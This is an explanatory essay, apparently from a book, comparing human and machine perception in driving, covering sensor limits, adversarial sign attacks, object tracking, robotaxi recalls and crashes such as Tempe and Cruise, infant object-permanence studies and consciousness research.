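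Reflective strips help drivers see pedestrians at night, but they can make a car's automatic braking less likely to respond. In January 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, published a test of automatic emergency braking in three 2023 models, using a dummy that crossed the road in the dark. A Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 88 per cent of runs and a Mazda CX-5 in 84 per cent, and reflective clothing made their performance worse. A Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in all but one run, so the fault is not inherent to the technology. People are very good at recognising a walking figure from a few moving points, but a network trained mostly on ordinarily dressed pedestrians may detect only bright bars.

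People also use light from objects they cannot yet see. At night, an approaching car's headlights brighten a bend or a guardrail before the car appears. *Provident Vehicle Detection at Night for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Ewecker, Asan and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier experiment by the same team, in which people noticed oncoming cars an average of 1.7 seconds before a production camera system did. A car travelling at 80 km/h covers 38 metres in that time.

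The usual way of labelling training images explains part of the delay. Labellers draw a box around each vehicle, so the network learns to find things with visible edges. A glow on a guardrail has no clear edge and is not where the car is. Ewecker and colleagues, who worked for Porsche, marked such glows with points instead and put a detector for them in a test car to dim its headlights in advance. A car can therefore use the same clue as a person if engineers include it. The 1.7-second figure is for one camera system from several years ago, not the current state of the art.

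Research networks have become much better at labelling dark scenes. In 2019 Christos Sakaridis and colleagues had a network trained on daytime streets label every part of night-time pictures of Zurich, and it scored 28.5 out of 100. By 2023 Lukas Hoyer and colleagues had reached about 60 by also training on unlabelled night pictures. The people who prepared the correct labels used daytime pictures of the same places to label the darkest areas, so some of what the networks missed would also have been invisible to people who saw only the night pictures.

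Weather interferes with sensors in more varied ways. Waymo (2022) lists reflections on wet roads that cameras pick up, fog and rain that alter sensor readings, and dirt or ice on the sensors themselves. Its engineers also used the raindrops on the sensor windows to classify the weather. Waymo (2025) claims that its software can tell snow, slush and ice from normal road and slow the car when grip is low, and Waymo (2026) says its sixth-generation system is suitable for places with extreme winters. These are a company's claims about its own product, so they are much weaker evidence than a controlled test.

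### Objects missing from the label list

Software that has no label for an object may still detect that something is there. But detectors learn from labelled examples, and this training can teach them to treat everything unlabelled as background.

In 2022 Kaican Li and colleagues tested this with CODA, a set of 1,500 road scenes, each with about four unusual objects, such as animals, debris and odd vehicles. The objects were either from new categories or strange examples of familiar ones. Detectors trained on large driving datasets found very few of them. Their average recall, a score that combines how many objects a detector finds with how accurately it places the boxes, was at most 12.8 per cent. A detector designed to find unknown objects was also unreliable.

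People labeled the objects in CODA, so by definition they found all of them. But unlike drivers, they knew they were looking for oddities and could study each picture for as long as they liked. A fair comparison would show the scenes briefly to people who did not know what to expect.

Vision-language models are less restricted, because they can describe an object in words that no driving dataset has used as a label. In a 2024 follow-up, researchers asked such models to describe CODA scenes and advise the driver. Even GPT-4V, then among the best, did not do this well. Later models are considerably stronger in general, so that result is probably out of date. But naming a strange object correctly is only part of the driver's task. A driver who sees a mattress come loose from a roof rack also has to anticipate where it will land.

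### Images altered to mislead

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice could make a network mislabel it. Researchers call such altered pictures adversarial images. They produce very different numbers inside the network than the original photographs do.

Physical objects can have the same effect. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues (2018) altered a stop sign in ways that looked like ordinary vandalism and filmed it from a moving car. A research classifier gave the wrong label they had aimed for in 84.8 per cent of the frames they checked, though any driver would have known it was a stop sign. The classifier was small and received a cropped picture of the sign, so the figure does not apply to a complete car.

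Tests on cars that people can buy have had mixed results. In 2020 the security company McAfee reported that a small change to a 35 mph sign had made a 2016 Tesla read it as 85 and begin to accelerate. Mobileye, which supplied the camera system, replied that a person could have misread the sign too. A newer version of the system did not make the mistake.

In the broadest test so far, Ningfei Wang and colleagues tried published attacks on the sign recognition in several commercial cars (*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, 2025). One attack worked every time against a particular function, but most did not carry over from one car to another, and attacks succeeded much less often than the laboratory studies had suggested. The researchers think memory is a major reason. Many of these systems retain a sign they have registered until the car has passed it,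 so an attacker would have to keep the sign hidden during the whole approach. The same memory makes a false sign more dangerous, since a brief misreading could be enough to register it.

These alterations have some effect on people too. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues (2018) showed people altered pictures for less than a tenth of a second and found that their answers shifted towards the label the alteration was meant to produce. Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit. They altered the same photograph in two ways, showed people both versions, and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 256. This shows that people are faintly sensitive to the alterations, but they had to choose one of the two pictures, and probably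 nobody mistook the object in it for a cat.

In a more direct comparison, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) trained networks specifically to resist alterations, but even the best one fell well short of their estimate for people. It correctly labelled about 74 per cent of altered pictures from a standard set of tiny photographs, while they estimated that people would get about 90 per cent. They put the human score below 100 per cent because some of the alterations had changed what the picture appeared to show, so a perfect score is the wrong target on this test.

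### Avoiding what the software cannot name

A car that keeps a grid of occupied space can steer around a sofa without identifying it. Engineers have used such occupancy grids since the 1980s. In a modern version, a neural network uses sensor data to estimate whether each small cube of space around the car is filled. Tesla presented a camera-based version in 2022. Because the network is trained to predict whether space is filled, which can be measured with lidar, for example, it can learn from objects that nobody has named.

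A network that marks which parts of space are filled may still do worse on unusual objects. Xiaoyu Tian and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark that divides space into cubes 40 centimetres across. Networks had to use camera images to mark the filled cubes and give each one a category. The score for a category is the number of cubes in both the prediction and the true answer, as a percentage of the cubes in either. Their own network scored 42 for cars but only 8 for "others", the category for objects outside the named kinds. The score of 8 exaggerates the danger, because a cube that the network correctly marked as filled but called a barrier counts as a mistake. Later networks have higher average scores.

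Thin objects are a problem for any grid, since a chain across a driveway fills almost none of each cube it passes through. In 2025 Waymo recalled its software over collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E034* records nine further collisions of this kind between February and December 2024, while the company was already working on improvements. A grid also treats a drifting plastic bag the same as a block of concrete. If the car brakes for both, it will sometimes brake hard unnecessarily, so the software still has to classify the object to avoid this.

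Another approach, anomaly detection, flags the parts of an image that seem unfamiliar. The simplest method flags anything whose highest softmax score is low, but an unknown object can easily receive a high score. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), a benchmark by Robin Chan and colleagues, tested this method on pictures of unusual objects. A threshold that caught 95 per cent of the unfamiliar pixels also flagged 72 per cent of the ordinary ones.

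Nazir Nayal and colleagues (2023) did much better by scoring each category separately and flagging regions that fit none of them. Their method wrongly flagged 4.6 per cent of ordinary pixels on the same pictures, and under 0.1 per cent on a set limited to obstacles on the road ahead. The best version was trained on unfamiliar objects taken from other photographs, so it is unclear how well it would handle stranger ones.

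In an image of two million pixels, 4.6 per cent is about 92,000 pixels, or a square 300 pixels on each side. At under 0.1 per cent, the false alarms would fit in a square about 45 pixels on each side. Even rare errors add up, because a camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour. If one in 10,000 led to a false alarm, the car would react to an obstacle that wasn't there three or four times an hour. Software can wait until an obstacle appears in several frames, but then it also reacts later to real ones. Unnecessary braking is dangerous when another car is close behind. In 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into Teslas after 354 complaints in nine months about sudden braking for no apparent reason, though complaints alone do not establish the cause.

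Combining sensors helps because the same conditions rarely cause all of them to fail. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that a Waymo manager described a set of lidar, radar, cameras and microphones at a public panel in November 2026 and called lidar "the most important piece of the puzzle". She added that lidar could identify a child faster than the human optic nerve could. That comparison makes little sense, because the optic nerve only carries signals and the brain classifies what is seen. In the car, too, software identifies the child, using the lidar's measurements.

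The best evidence for combining sensors comes from Mario Bijelic and colleagues (2020), who drove 10,000 kilometres through northern Europe to record fog, snow and rain. At each place in the scene, their network gave more weight to whichever sensor was delivering more information, so a camera blinded by fog counted for less. In difficult scenes it beat earlier ways of combining sensors by more than 8 percentage points of average precision, a common detection score. This is encouraging because the network was trained only on clear weather. However, additional sensors do not help if they all detect a hazard and the software then makes the wrong decision.

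### Waymo's flooded-road recall

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, slowed down at a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, then drove in. Floodwater from Salado Creek swept it away, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026). On 4 April another empty Waymo had to be pulled out of high water elsewhere in the city.

Waymo recalled the software in 3,791 vehicles. According to its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed", so it had not mistaken the water for dry road. Waymo describes the defect as a failure to stop: on faster roads, its vehicles slowed after detecting such water but kept going. It left the section for the cause blank, whereas in the recall over closed motorway lanes it named failure to recognise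 the construction zone as a possible cause.

The word "potentially" is compatible with two different faults. The software may have wrongly classified the flood as passable, or it may have classified it as uncertain but had no rule to stop in that case. Flood depth is hard to measure from a car because muddy water hides the road from cameras and still water can reflect lidar pulses away. An occupancy grid would not necessarily help, since the surface of a flood is about as flat as a road.

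People often make the same misjudgement. According to the US National Weather Service, more than half of flood drownings in America happen when someone drives into dangerous water, and 30 centimetres of fast-moving water can carry away most cars. But a person who is unsure can watch another car go through first, or look at how far the water comes up a fence.

On the day of the incident, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules so that its cars would avoid faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. This first remedy did not change how the cars handled water. NHTSA noted in its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that the permanent remedy was still under development, and required Waymo to file an amended report describing it. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) quotes the company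 calling the problem "specific to higher-speed roadways".

A restriction of this kind works only if the company knows that a flood is likely. Later in May, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before forecasters had issued a flash-flood advisory. *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, gives the account of a passenger, a videographer at the newspaper, whose car got stuck three times. The car first pulled into a flooded car park, then drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Under a bridge, it chose the lane with more water while other cars moved more easily through the lane beside it. Remote staff had to reverse it out twice. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about floods not caused by weather, such as those from a burst water main.

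The opposite error had also occurred. In early May a Waymo stalled at water on a street in Austin, and witnesses said human drivers in the next lane drove through without difficulty, Traffic Technology Today reports. By 25 May the company had suspended service in six cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

When the cars returned to San Antonio in September, Waymo said it had made its weather alerts respond faster and improved the software's ability to detect floodwater and adjust the car's route, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026) reports that the service opened to everyone in October. Texas Public Radio notes that the company considered the problem fixed by then. Better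 detection would be a more general solution than avoiding forecast rain, but it addresses the April incident only if the software also stops the car when the water may be too deep.

When heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco on 18 November, this time Waymo's cars stopped. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that one stood in a flooded pedestrian crossing while traffic drove around it, and that others blocked junctions. Waymo paused its service in the city because of these stoppages. Stopping is much safer than driving into a creek, but a car stopped in a junction can hold up an ambulance. Waymo had not yet explained the stoppages when Engadget reported them, so it is unclear whether the software judged the water too deep or could not tell how deep it was.

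## Keeping track of one object over time

A driver who sees a cyclist pass behind a parked van expects the same cyclist to come out the other side. A photograph of the street cannot be used to test that expectation, because the van hides the cyclist. To drive well, a person or a car has to recognize that what it senses at different moments comes from the same object, even when the object goes out of sight or turns out not to be what it first seemed.

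### What infants expect of hidden objects

The psychologist Jean Piaget studied how children develop object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. He noticed that infants younger than about eight months would reach for a toy but give up if he covered it with a cloth, and he concluded that they did not yet have object permanence. But an infant could know that the toy was there and still be unable to plan the movements needed to uncover it.

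In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman avoided this problem by measuring how long infants looked, since infants tend to look longer at things they do not expect. Five-month-olds watched a screen swing back and forth through half a circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The researchers then placed a box behind it. In one version the screen rose, hid the box and stopped when it reached the box. In the other it swung all the way over, as if the box were no longer there. The infants looked longer at the second version, even though they had already grown bored of that movement.

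Susan Rivera and colleagues reported in 1999 that infants looked longer at the full swing whether or not a box stood in the way, perhaps just because it contains more movement. Baillargeon had found no such preference when she ran the experiment without a box. Other experiments without a swinging screen have also found that young infants respond to hidden objects, so the evidence does not depend on this experiment alone. Psychologists still disagree about how much the infants understand.

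A 1996 experiment by Fei Xu and Susan Carey is more relevant to cars. A toy duck came out from one side of a screen and went back, and then a toy truck did the same on the other side. When the screen dropped to reveal only one toy, twelve-month-olds looked longer, as though they had expected two, but ten-month-olds did not. If the ten-month-olds had first seen both toys at once, in different places, they too expected two. Infants of that age seem to count objects mainly by where they are and how they move, and only later by what kind of thing they are. Teresa Wilcox and Baillargeon found that younger infants can also use an object's appearance if the task is simple enough, so the exact age is uncertain. Some driving software has instead put kind first, making an object's identity depend on its label.

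### Object files

In a 1992 paper, Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs described how adults might keep track of an object over time. They began with the onlookers in the Superman stories, who point at the sky and call the same thing a bird, then a plane, then Superman. The label changes twice, but the onlookers think they are watching one object throughout. The researchers proposed that the visual system opens a temporary record, which they called an object file, for each object it is following. The object's continuous movement through space and time holds the file together. The file contains the object's colour, shape and label, which can all be updated while the file stays open.

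To test this, they showed people two shapes, such as a square and a triangle, with a letter briefly visible in each. The empty shapes then moved to new positions. A single letter appeared in one of them, and the viewer had to name it as fast as possible. People were faster when the letter had earlier been in the same shape than when it had been in the other one. Recent exposure alone does not explain the difference, because they had seen both letters equally recently. The letter's place on the screen does not explain it either, because the shapes had moved. The natural explanation is that the visual system had stored each letter in the file for its shape, and checked that file when a new letter appeared in the shape.

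The advantage is only a few tens of milliseconds and appears when people name letters on a screen, so it is indirect evidence about people in traffic. But Nicholaus Noles, Brian Scholl and Stephen Mitroff found in 2005 that it persisted for at least eight seconds.

People can also keep track of objects that pass behind other things. Scholl and Zenon Pylyshyn asked volunteers to follow several moving items among others that looked identical. The volunteers did almost as well when the items passed behind bars as when they stayed in view, as long as each item disappeared gradually at the bar's edge. They did much worse if the items instead shrank to nothing and then grew back. Apparently, people use how something disappears as a clue to whether it still exists. But they can follow only about four such items at once, far fewer than software can.

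### How driving software links detections

Tracking software keeps a list of tracks, each with an estimated position, size and speed, and repeats the same few steps whenever new sensor data arrives.

The software first works out where each object should be by now. In the simplest version it assumes that the object has kept its speed $v$ for the interval $\Delta t$:

$$\hat{x}=x+v\,\Delta t$$

It then pairs these predicted positions with the new detections. A standard method scores every possible pair by distance or overlap and picks the set of pairs with the best total. For each pair, it corrects the prediction using the measured position $z$:

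$$x_{\text{new}}=\hat{x}+K(z-\hat{x})$$

The number $K$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how reliable the sensor is compared with the prediction. Suppose a pedestrian is 2 metres from the kerb and walking away from it at 1.5 metres a second. A tenth of a second later, the predicted distance is 2.15 metres. If the detector measures 2.25 metres and $K$ is 0.3, the new estimate is 2.18 metres. This procedure is a simple form of the Kalman filter, which engineers have used to track aircraft and spacecraft since the 1960s.

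A detection that matches no track starts a new one. A track that matches no detection is harder, because the object may have left, the detector may have missed it, or a van may be hiding it. The software can continue the track by prediction alone, but the uncertainty grows. If the pedestrian's speed could be off by 0.3 metres a second, then after two seconds behind the van her position could be off by 0.6 metres. At some point the software has to delete the track. If it does so too early, it will treat her as a new object when she reappears. If it waits too long, the car may brake for someone who has gone indoors, or the software may attach her track to the next person who walks out.

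Early trackers kept an object's track only briefly after they stopped detecting it. SORT, a widely copied tracker that Alex Bewley and colleagues published in 2016, dropped a track after a single missed frame. Its successor, DeepSORT, kept tracks for up to 30 missed frames, or about a second of typical video, and also compared what objects looked like. That cut the number of times a track jumped to the wrong person by 45 per cent. Most trackers threw away detections with low scores, which half-hidden people often get. ByteTrack (2021) tried to match those detections to existing tracks before discarding them.

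Many research trackers match a detection only to a track with the same label, which prevents a pedestrian's track from switching to a passing car but can break the track if the label changes. The label also helps predict where the object will go next, since a car usually follows its lane and moves in the direction it is pointing, while a pedestrian can turn on the spot.

These assumptions can fail even when the label is right. Waymo's first recall, in 2024, followed two collisions with the same pickup truck while a tow truck was pulling it, according to Engadget's *Waymo issues recall after one its self-driving taxis crashed into a pole*. Waymo blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck. The cars' software mispredicted the pickup's path because the pickup was not moving the way a vehicle at that angle normally does. A human driver who saw the tow truck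 would probably have known that the pickup had to follow it.

### Tempe, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car had been approaching in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph, with one employee behind the wheel to supervise the system. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software had recorded.

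| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
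| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane |

The sensors worked fairly well. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, although she becomes visible in the video from the car's forward cameras only about two seconds before it. But the system never labelled her a "pedestrian". The NTSB attributes this to her not being at a crossing, because the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

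Each time her label changed, the software stopped using her tracking history to predict her path. Without that history it had no record of her moving, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software combined that history with the typical goal of the labelled object, which for a vehicle or a bicycle was to travel along its lane. It therefore alternated between predicting that she would stand still and that she would move parallel to the car, while she was walking steadily across the car's path.

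The investigation's measurements put her roughly nine metres from the point of impact when the system first detected her, so she was walking at about 1.6 metres a second. A tracker that ignored the label and extended her path in a straight line could have predicted several seconds ahead that she would be in the car's lane, although this is a judgement made with hindsight, and real sensor data is noisy. A change of label may also mean that the tracker has joined two different objects by mistake. But the object-file account suggests that it is better to change the label and keep the motion. After the crash, Uber altered its software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

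Keeping the history might not have been enough. At 3.9 seconds the software had a short history, but it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane because it had labelled her a vehicle. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing, but it could predict a path across the road from their observed speed if it kept labelling them as pedestrians. The right label would therefore also have helped, mainly because the software would then have relied on her movement.

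### Whether the car could have stopped

The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph, or 19.2 metres a second. At that speed it would cover 23 metres in the time left. The distance needed to stop from speed $v$ with constant deceleration $a$ is

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Tempe police estimated that the car could slow at an average of 0.92 g (9.0 metres per second squared) on that road. At that rate it needed 20.5 metres to stop, so it could only just have stopped in time if it had braked fully at once. A delay of a tenth of a second would have taken up most of the spare distance.

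But Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, and at that rate the car would have needed 26 metres to stop. It had also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared each second, so reaching the maximum would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the time that remained. With both limits, stopping would have taken about 39 metres.

The system did not brake even that hard. When it detected an emergency, it entered what Uber called action suppression, a one-second period in which it held off braking while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to take over. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for nothing. The system did not warn the operator when this period began. When the period ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer avoid a collision within the limits.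 In that case, the design called for a sound and a gradual slowdown. It did not allow hard braking only to make a collision less severe.

Braking straight away at 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 15. With the limit on how quickly braking could build up, it would have been about 34. So removing the one-second wait would have achieved little unless Uber had also relaxed that limit. An earlier correct prediction would have made far more difference. When the software labelled Herzberg a bicycle travelling along the left lane, 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding either limit.

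The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two radars might have interfered with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and found that its system would have avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the rest. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and it has an obvious interest in the result. Still, the simulation illustrates how a car can avoid someone who is crossing without stopping completely, because slowing down gives the person time to get clear.

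The NTSB's official probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip, and it included none of the problems above. She was streaming a television programme, and she looked down about six seconds before impact and up about one second before it. Investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity. They listed Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against operators' growing complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

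The investigators did not name the software's failure as the probable cause. Uber was testing an unfinished system that everyone expected to make mistakes, and the operator was there to catch them. The investigators did fault the company for not managing the risk from the software's known limits, including its inability to predict the path of someone crossing between junctions.

### A person under the car

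In Tempe, the software never consistently classified the object it was tracking. A Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco correctly identified a pedestrian but then lost track of where she was. On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of the robotaxi in the next lane, which hit her too. The robotaxi stopped, then moved again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it, according to the investigation report that Cruise (2024) released. She was seriously injured but survived.

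Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent concluded that the robotaxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked the woman before the Nissan hit her. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors the software made afterwards: it did not detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and miscalculated the car's own position. Together, these errors led the car to keep driving when it should have made an emergency stop.

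Some of this resembles a lack of object permanence. A woman had been in front of the car, the car had hit something, and she had not reappeared. A human driver could infer from this that she might be underneath, without seeing her. Exponent also found that her feet and lower legs stayed in view of a side camera, and that the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. So the failure was also partly one of perception. Detectors learn mostly from people who are standing or walking, and a pair of legs beside a wheel looks very different.

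The design made the consequences worse. After some kinds of collision, it is sensible to move a car out of traffic, because a stopped car can cause another crash, but only if nobody is under the car. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer who analysed the published investigation, concludes that a car needs an accurate model of the scene after a collision before it decides what to do. One could add that when a person the car was tracking disappears at the moment of an impact, the software should treat her absence as a reason not to move.

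Exponent's report, which Fox Business describes as commissioned by Cruise's owner, General Motors, said that a human driver would have done better. This is plausible for an attentive driver, who would probably have seen the first collision and stopped to look. But it doesn't show that drivers in general would do better, since the driver who first hit the woman drove away.

### An officer who passed out of view

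A car can also lose track of an instruction, as in the crash behind Waymo's November 2026 recall over hand signals. According to the recall filing, as summarised by the car news site AutoSpies (2026), officers were directing traffic at a junction on 8 May 2026 when one of them signalled a Waymo car to stop, which it did. Crossing traffic then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times also reports that the car followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer.

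A crash report that Waymo sent to the regulator in May, copied in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), probably describes the same event, though the exact day is redacted. According to the report, the crash happened in Austin, Texas, at 10:01 in the morning. The Waymo stopped, entered the junction "after cross traffic cleared", and slowed to yield to a car that an officer had directed through. The two cars collided at 8 mph. Nobody reported an injury, but both vehicles were towed away. This earlier account mentions neither an instruction to the Waymo to stop nor a blocked view, so a reader could easily take the crash for an ordinary misjudgement at a busy junction.

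AutoSpies attributes the failure to the car forgetting the officer's order, which could mean two things. The tracker may have dropped the officer when traffic blocked the view, and the order may have been lost with the track. Or the software may have kept a record of the officer but treated the signal as valid only while it was visible. Better tracking would fix the first fault but not the second, because an order to stop has no position or speed to track. It remains in force until the officer cancels it, even when no one can see the officer's hand.

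Some kinds of traffic control are easier to treat this way than others. A car's software can store a speed limit until the car passes another sign, and a traffic light keeps displaying its signal. But an officer may signal once, turn to face the other road, and assume that the first driver will wait. Human drivers mostly understand this because they know what the officer is trying to do. For software, engineers have to decide how long the car should obey a signal that is no longer visible, just as they have to decide when to delete a track. If the order never expires, the car could keep waiting at the junction after the officer has left.

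Waymo began installing an update in mid-September and finished in early November, about six months after the crash. Rivers notes that the recall appears to cover the company's whole driverless fleet. One crash does not show how often the cars made this mistake, because a junction that looked empty would usually have been empty.

### How well newer trackers handle hidden objects

Trackers have improved a great deal since Tempe. One obstacle was the training data, because people cannot accurately label the position of something they cannot see. In 2021 Pavel Tokmakov and colleagues addressed this by training a tracker on simulated street scenes, in which the simulator records the position of every car and pedestrian, even hidden ones. They then applied the tracker to real video. In 2023 Ziqi Pang and colleagues built a tracker for cars that have several cameras. It predicts each object's path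 several seconds ahead and uses that path to keep tracking the object while it is out of sight. They reported 90 per cent fewer identity switches, in which a track jumps from one object to another, than with earlier trackers of the same kind.

Newer tests suggest that programs still struggle with long or confusing disappearances. MOSEv2, released by Henghui Ding and colleagues in 2025, is a set of about 5,000 videos. In many of them, objects disappear and return, sometimes among similar-looking ones, and a program has to mark the exact outline of a chosen object throughout. SAM 2, a leading general-purpose tracker from Meta, scored 76.4 out of 100 on the previous version of the test but only 50.9 on MOSEv2. Its successor, SAM 3, scored about 60 later that year. These programs use ordinary video without lidar, and the videos were chosen to be hard, so the scores are a poor guide to how often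 a robotaxi loses a pedestrian. They do show that a program that tracks visible objects well may still track hidden ones poorly.

Quentin Garrido and colleagues (2025) gave a version of the infants' test to V-JEPA, a Meta network that had learned by predicting missing parts of ordinary videos. They showed it pairs of clips, one of a possible event and one of an impossible event, such as an object that disappears behind a screen and is gone when the screen drops. They measured how far each clip departed from the network's predictions, where the infant studies had measured looking time. On one standard set of clips, the impossible one departed further in 98 per cent of pairs. Nobody had programmed the network to expect objects to persist, so some of that expectation can come from watching videos.

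The result did not carry over well to more complicated scenes. A few months later, Meta researchers published IntPhys 2, a harder test with more realistic settings and longer sequences. Most of the models they tried did no better than guessing, while people were almost always right. Models released since then may do better. The contrast also makes the 98 per cent harder to interpret, since a network could pick out the impossible clip in simple scenes by noticing an abrupt change in the picture, without representing an object that continues to exist. Psychologists have made much the same objection to the infant experiments.

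Memory does not help a car respond to a person it has not yet detected. NHTSA (2026) reports that in January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The car had no earlier track of the child to keep. A careful driver on that street would slow down because the children, the crossing guard and the parked cars suggest that someone might step out.

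Software can do something similar by working out which areas its sensors cannot see and how quickly a person could emerge from them. If a child might appear 10 metres ahead, and the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 20 mph or less. Driving that slowly past every parked car would make journeys very slow, so the software also has to estimate how likely somebody is to be there. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the Waymo car had been cautious enough for a street outside a school.

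## What makes human perception conscious, and whether a machine's could be

A driver who slows down for a child between parked cars experiences the colours and depth of the street and the child coming into view. The experiments on shape, errors, odd poses and tracking could not measure this experience, because they recorded only what people and networks did. To judge whether a machine could have experiences, researchers mostly start by studying what changes in a person's brain when they become aware of something.

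### Four meanings of "conscious"

In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished two kinds of consciousness that researchers had been treating as one. Phenomenal consciousness is experience itself, such as how red brake lights look to a driver. A driver has access consciousness of the brake lights if information about them is available for reasoning, reporting and controlling action. Most researchers accept that these are different concepts but disagree about whether one ever occurs without the other.

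The philosopher Ned Block thinks people can experience more than they can report, partly because of an experiment from 1960. George Sperling showed people twelve letters in three rows for a twentieth of a second, and they could name only about four. But when a tone played just after the letters disappeared indicated which row to report, they could name about three of its four letters, whichever row it was. Block concludes that they had experienced nearly all the letters but could report only a few. His critics reply that people may have experienced only a blur of letter-like shapes until the tone prompted them to retrieve a row from an unconscious store. The results fit both accounts because researchers learn about experience from reports, and people can report only what they have access to.

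Doctors often use "conscious" to mean awake, but being awake is different from having experiences. Dreamers have experiences while asleep, and some patients with brain injuries open their eyes and have cycles of sleep and waking but show no sign of awareness. Dehaene, Lau and Kouider (2017), in *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?*, leave wakefulness aside because for a machine it amounts to being switched on.

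Self-awareness means representing oneself, including one's body, abilities and mistakes. A driver concentrating on a difficult bend may have vivid experiences without thinking about herself. A car's software precisely tracks the car's own position and speed, but few people would take this as a sign of experience.

### Blindsight and masked pictures

Some people with damage to V1, the first visual area of the cortex, say they see nothing in part of their view but can still answer questions about what is there. Researchers call this blindsight. The first patient they studied at length, known as DB, had lost the right V1 in an operation for a tumour and reported seeing nothing on the left. Stanbury (2020) collects the results in *Do we have Unconscious Perception?*. When researchers pressed DB to guess whether the stripes on an unseen circle were horizontal or vertical, he was right 90 to 95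 per cent of the time. Decades later, he could identify outline drawings of animals in the blind area with up to 90 per cent accuracy.

Blindsight is patchy. *Relating Blindsight and AI* (Bensemann, Bao et al., 2021) reports that patients can point towards a flash of light, judge which way a single light moved, and tell some colours apart. DB could tell an X from an O. But patients who can identify a triangle fail to say whether it points up or down, and they cannot judge the overall direction of a group of objects when most of them drift one way. They also need brighter or longer-lasting stimuli than people with normal vision. However, when an illusion makes an object look larger than it is, most people open their hand too wide as they reach for it, while patients reaching into the blind area match their grip to its real size.

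People with undamaged brains also process pictures that they do not report seeing. In one experiment that Dehaene and colleagues describe, a face appeared for 50 milliseconds between other images that masked it, followed by a clearly visible face. People recognised the visible face faster if the hidden one had shown the same person, even from a different angle. The brain had apparently identified the person in the hidden picture despite the different viewpoint. Engineers took a long time to write software that could recognise faces across such changes.

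Masks work only for very brief pictures. To hide one for longer, researchers show a rapidly changing coloured pattern to one eye and the picture to the other. In a 2006 study by Yi Jiang and colleagues, the hidden picture showed a naked man or woman. Viewers said they had seen only the pattern, and they did no better than chance when tested on the picture. The picture still drew or repelled their attention, depending on their sexual preferences.

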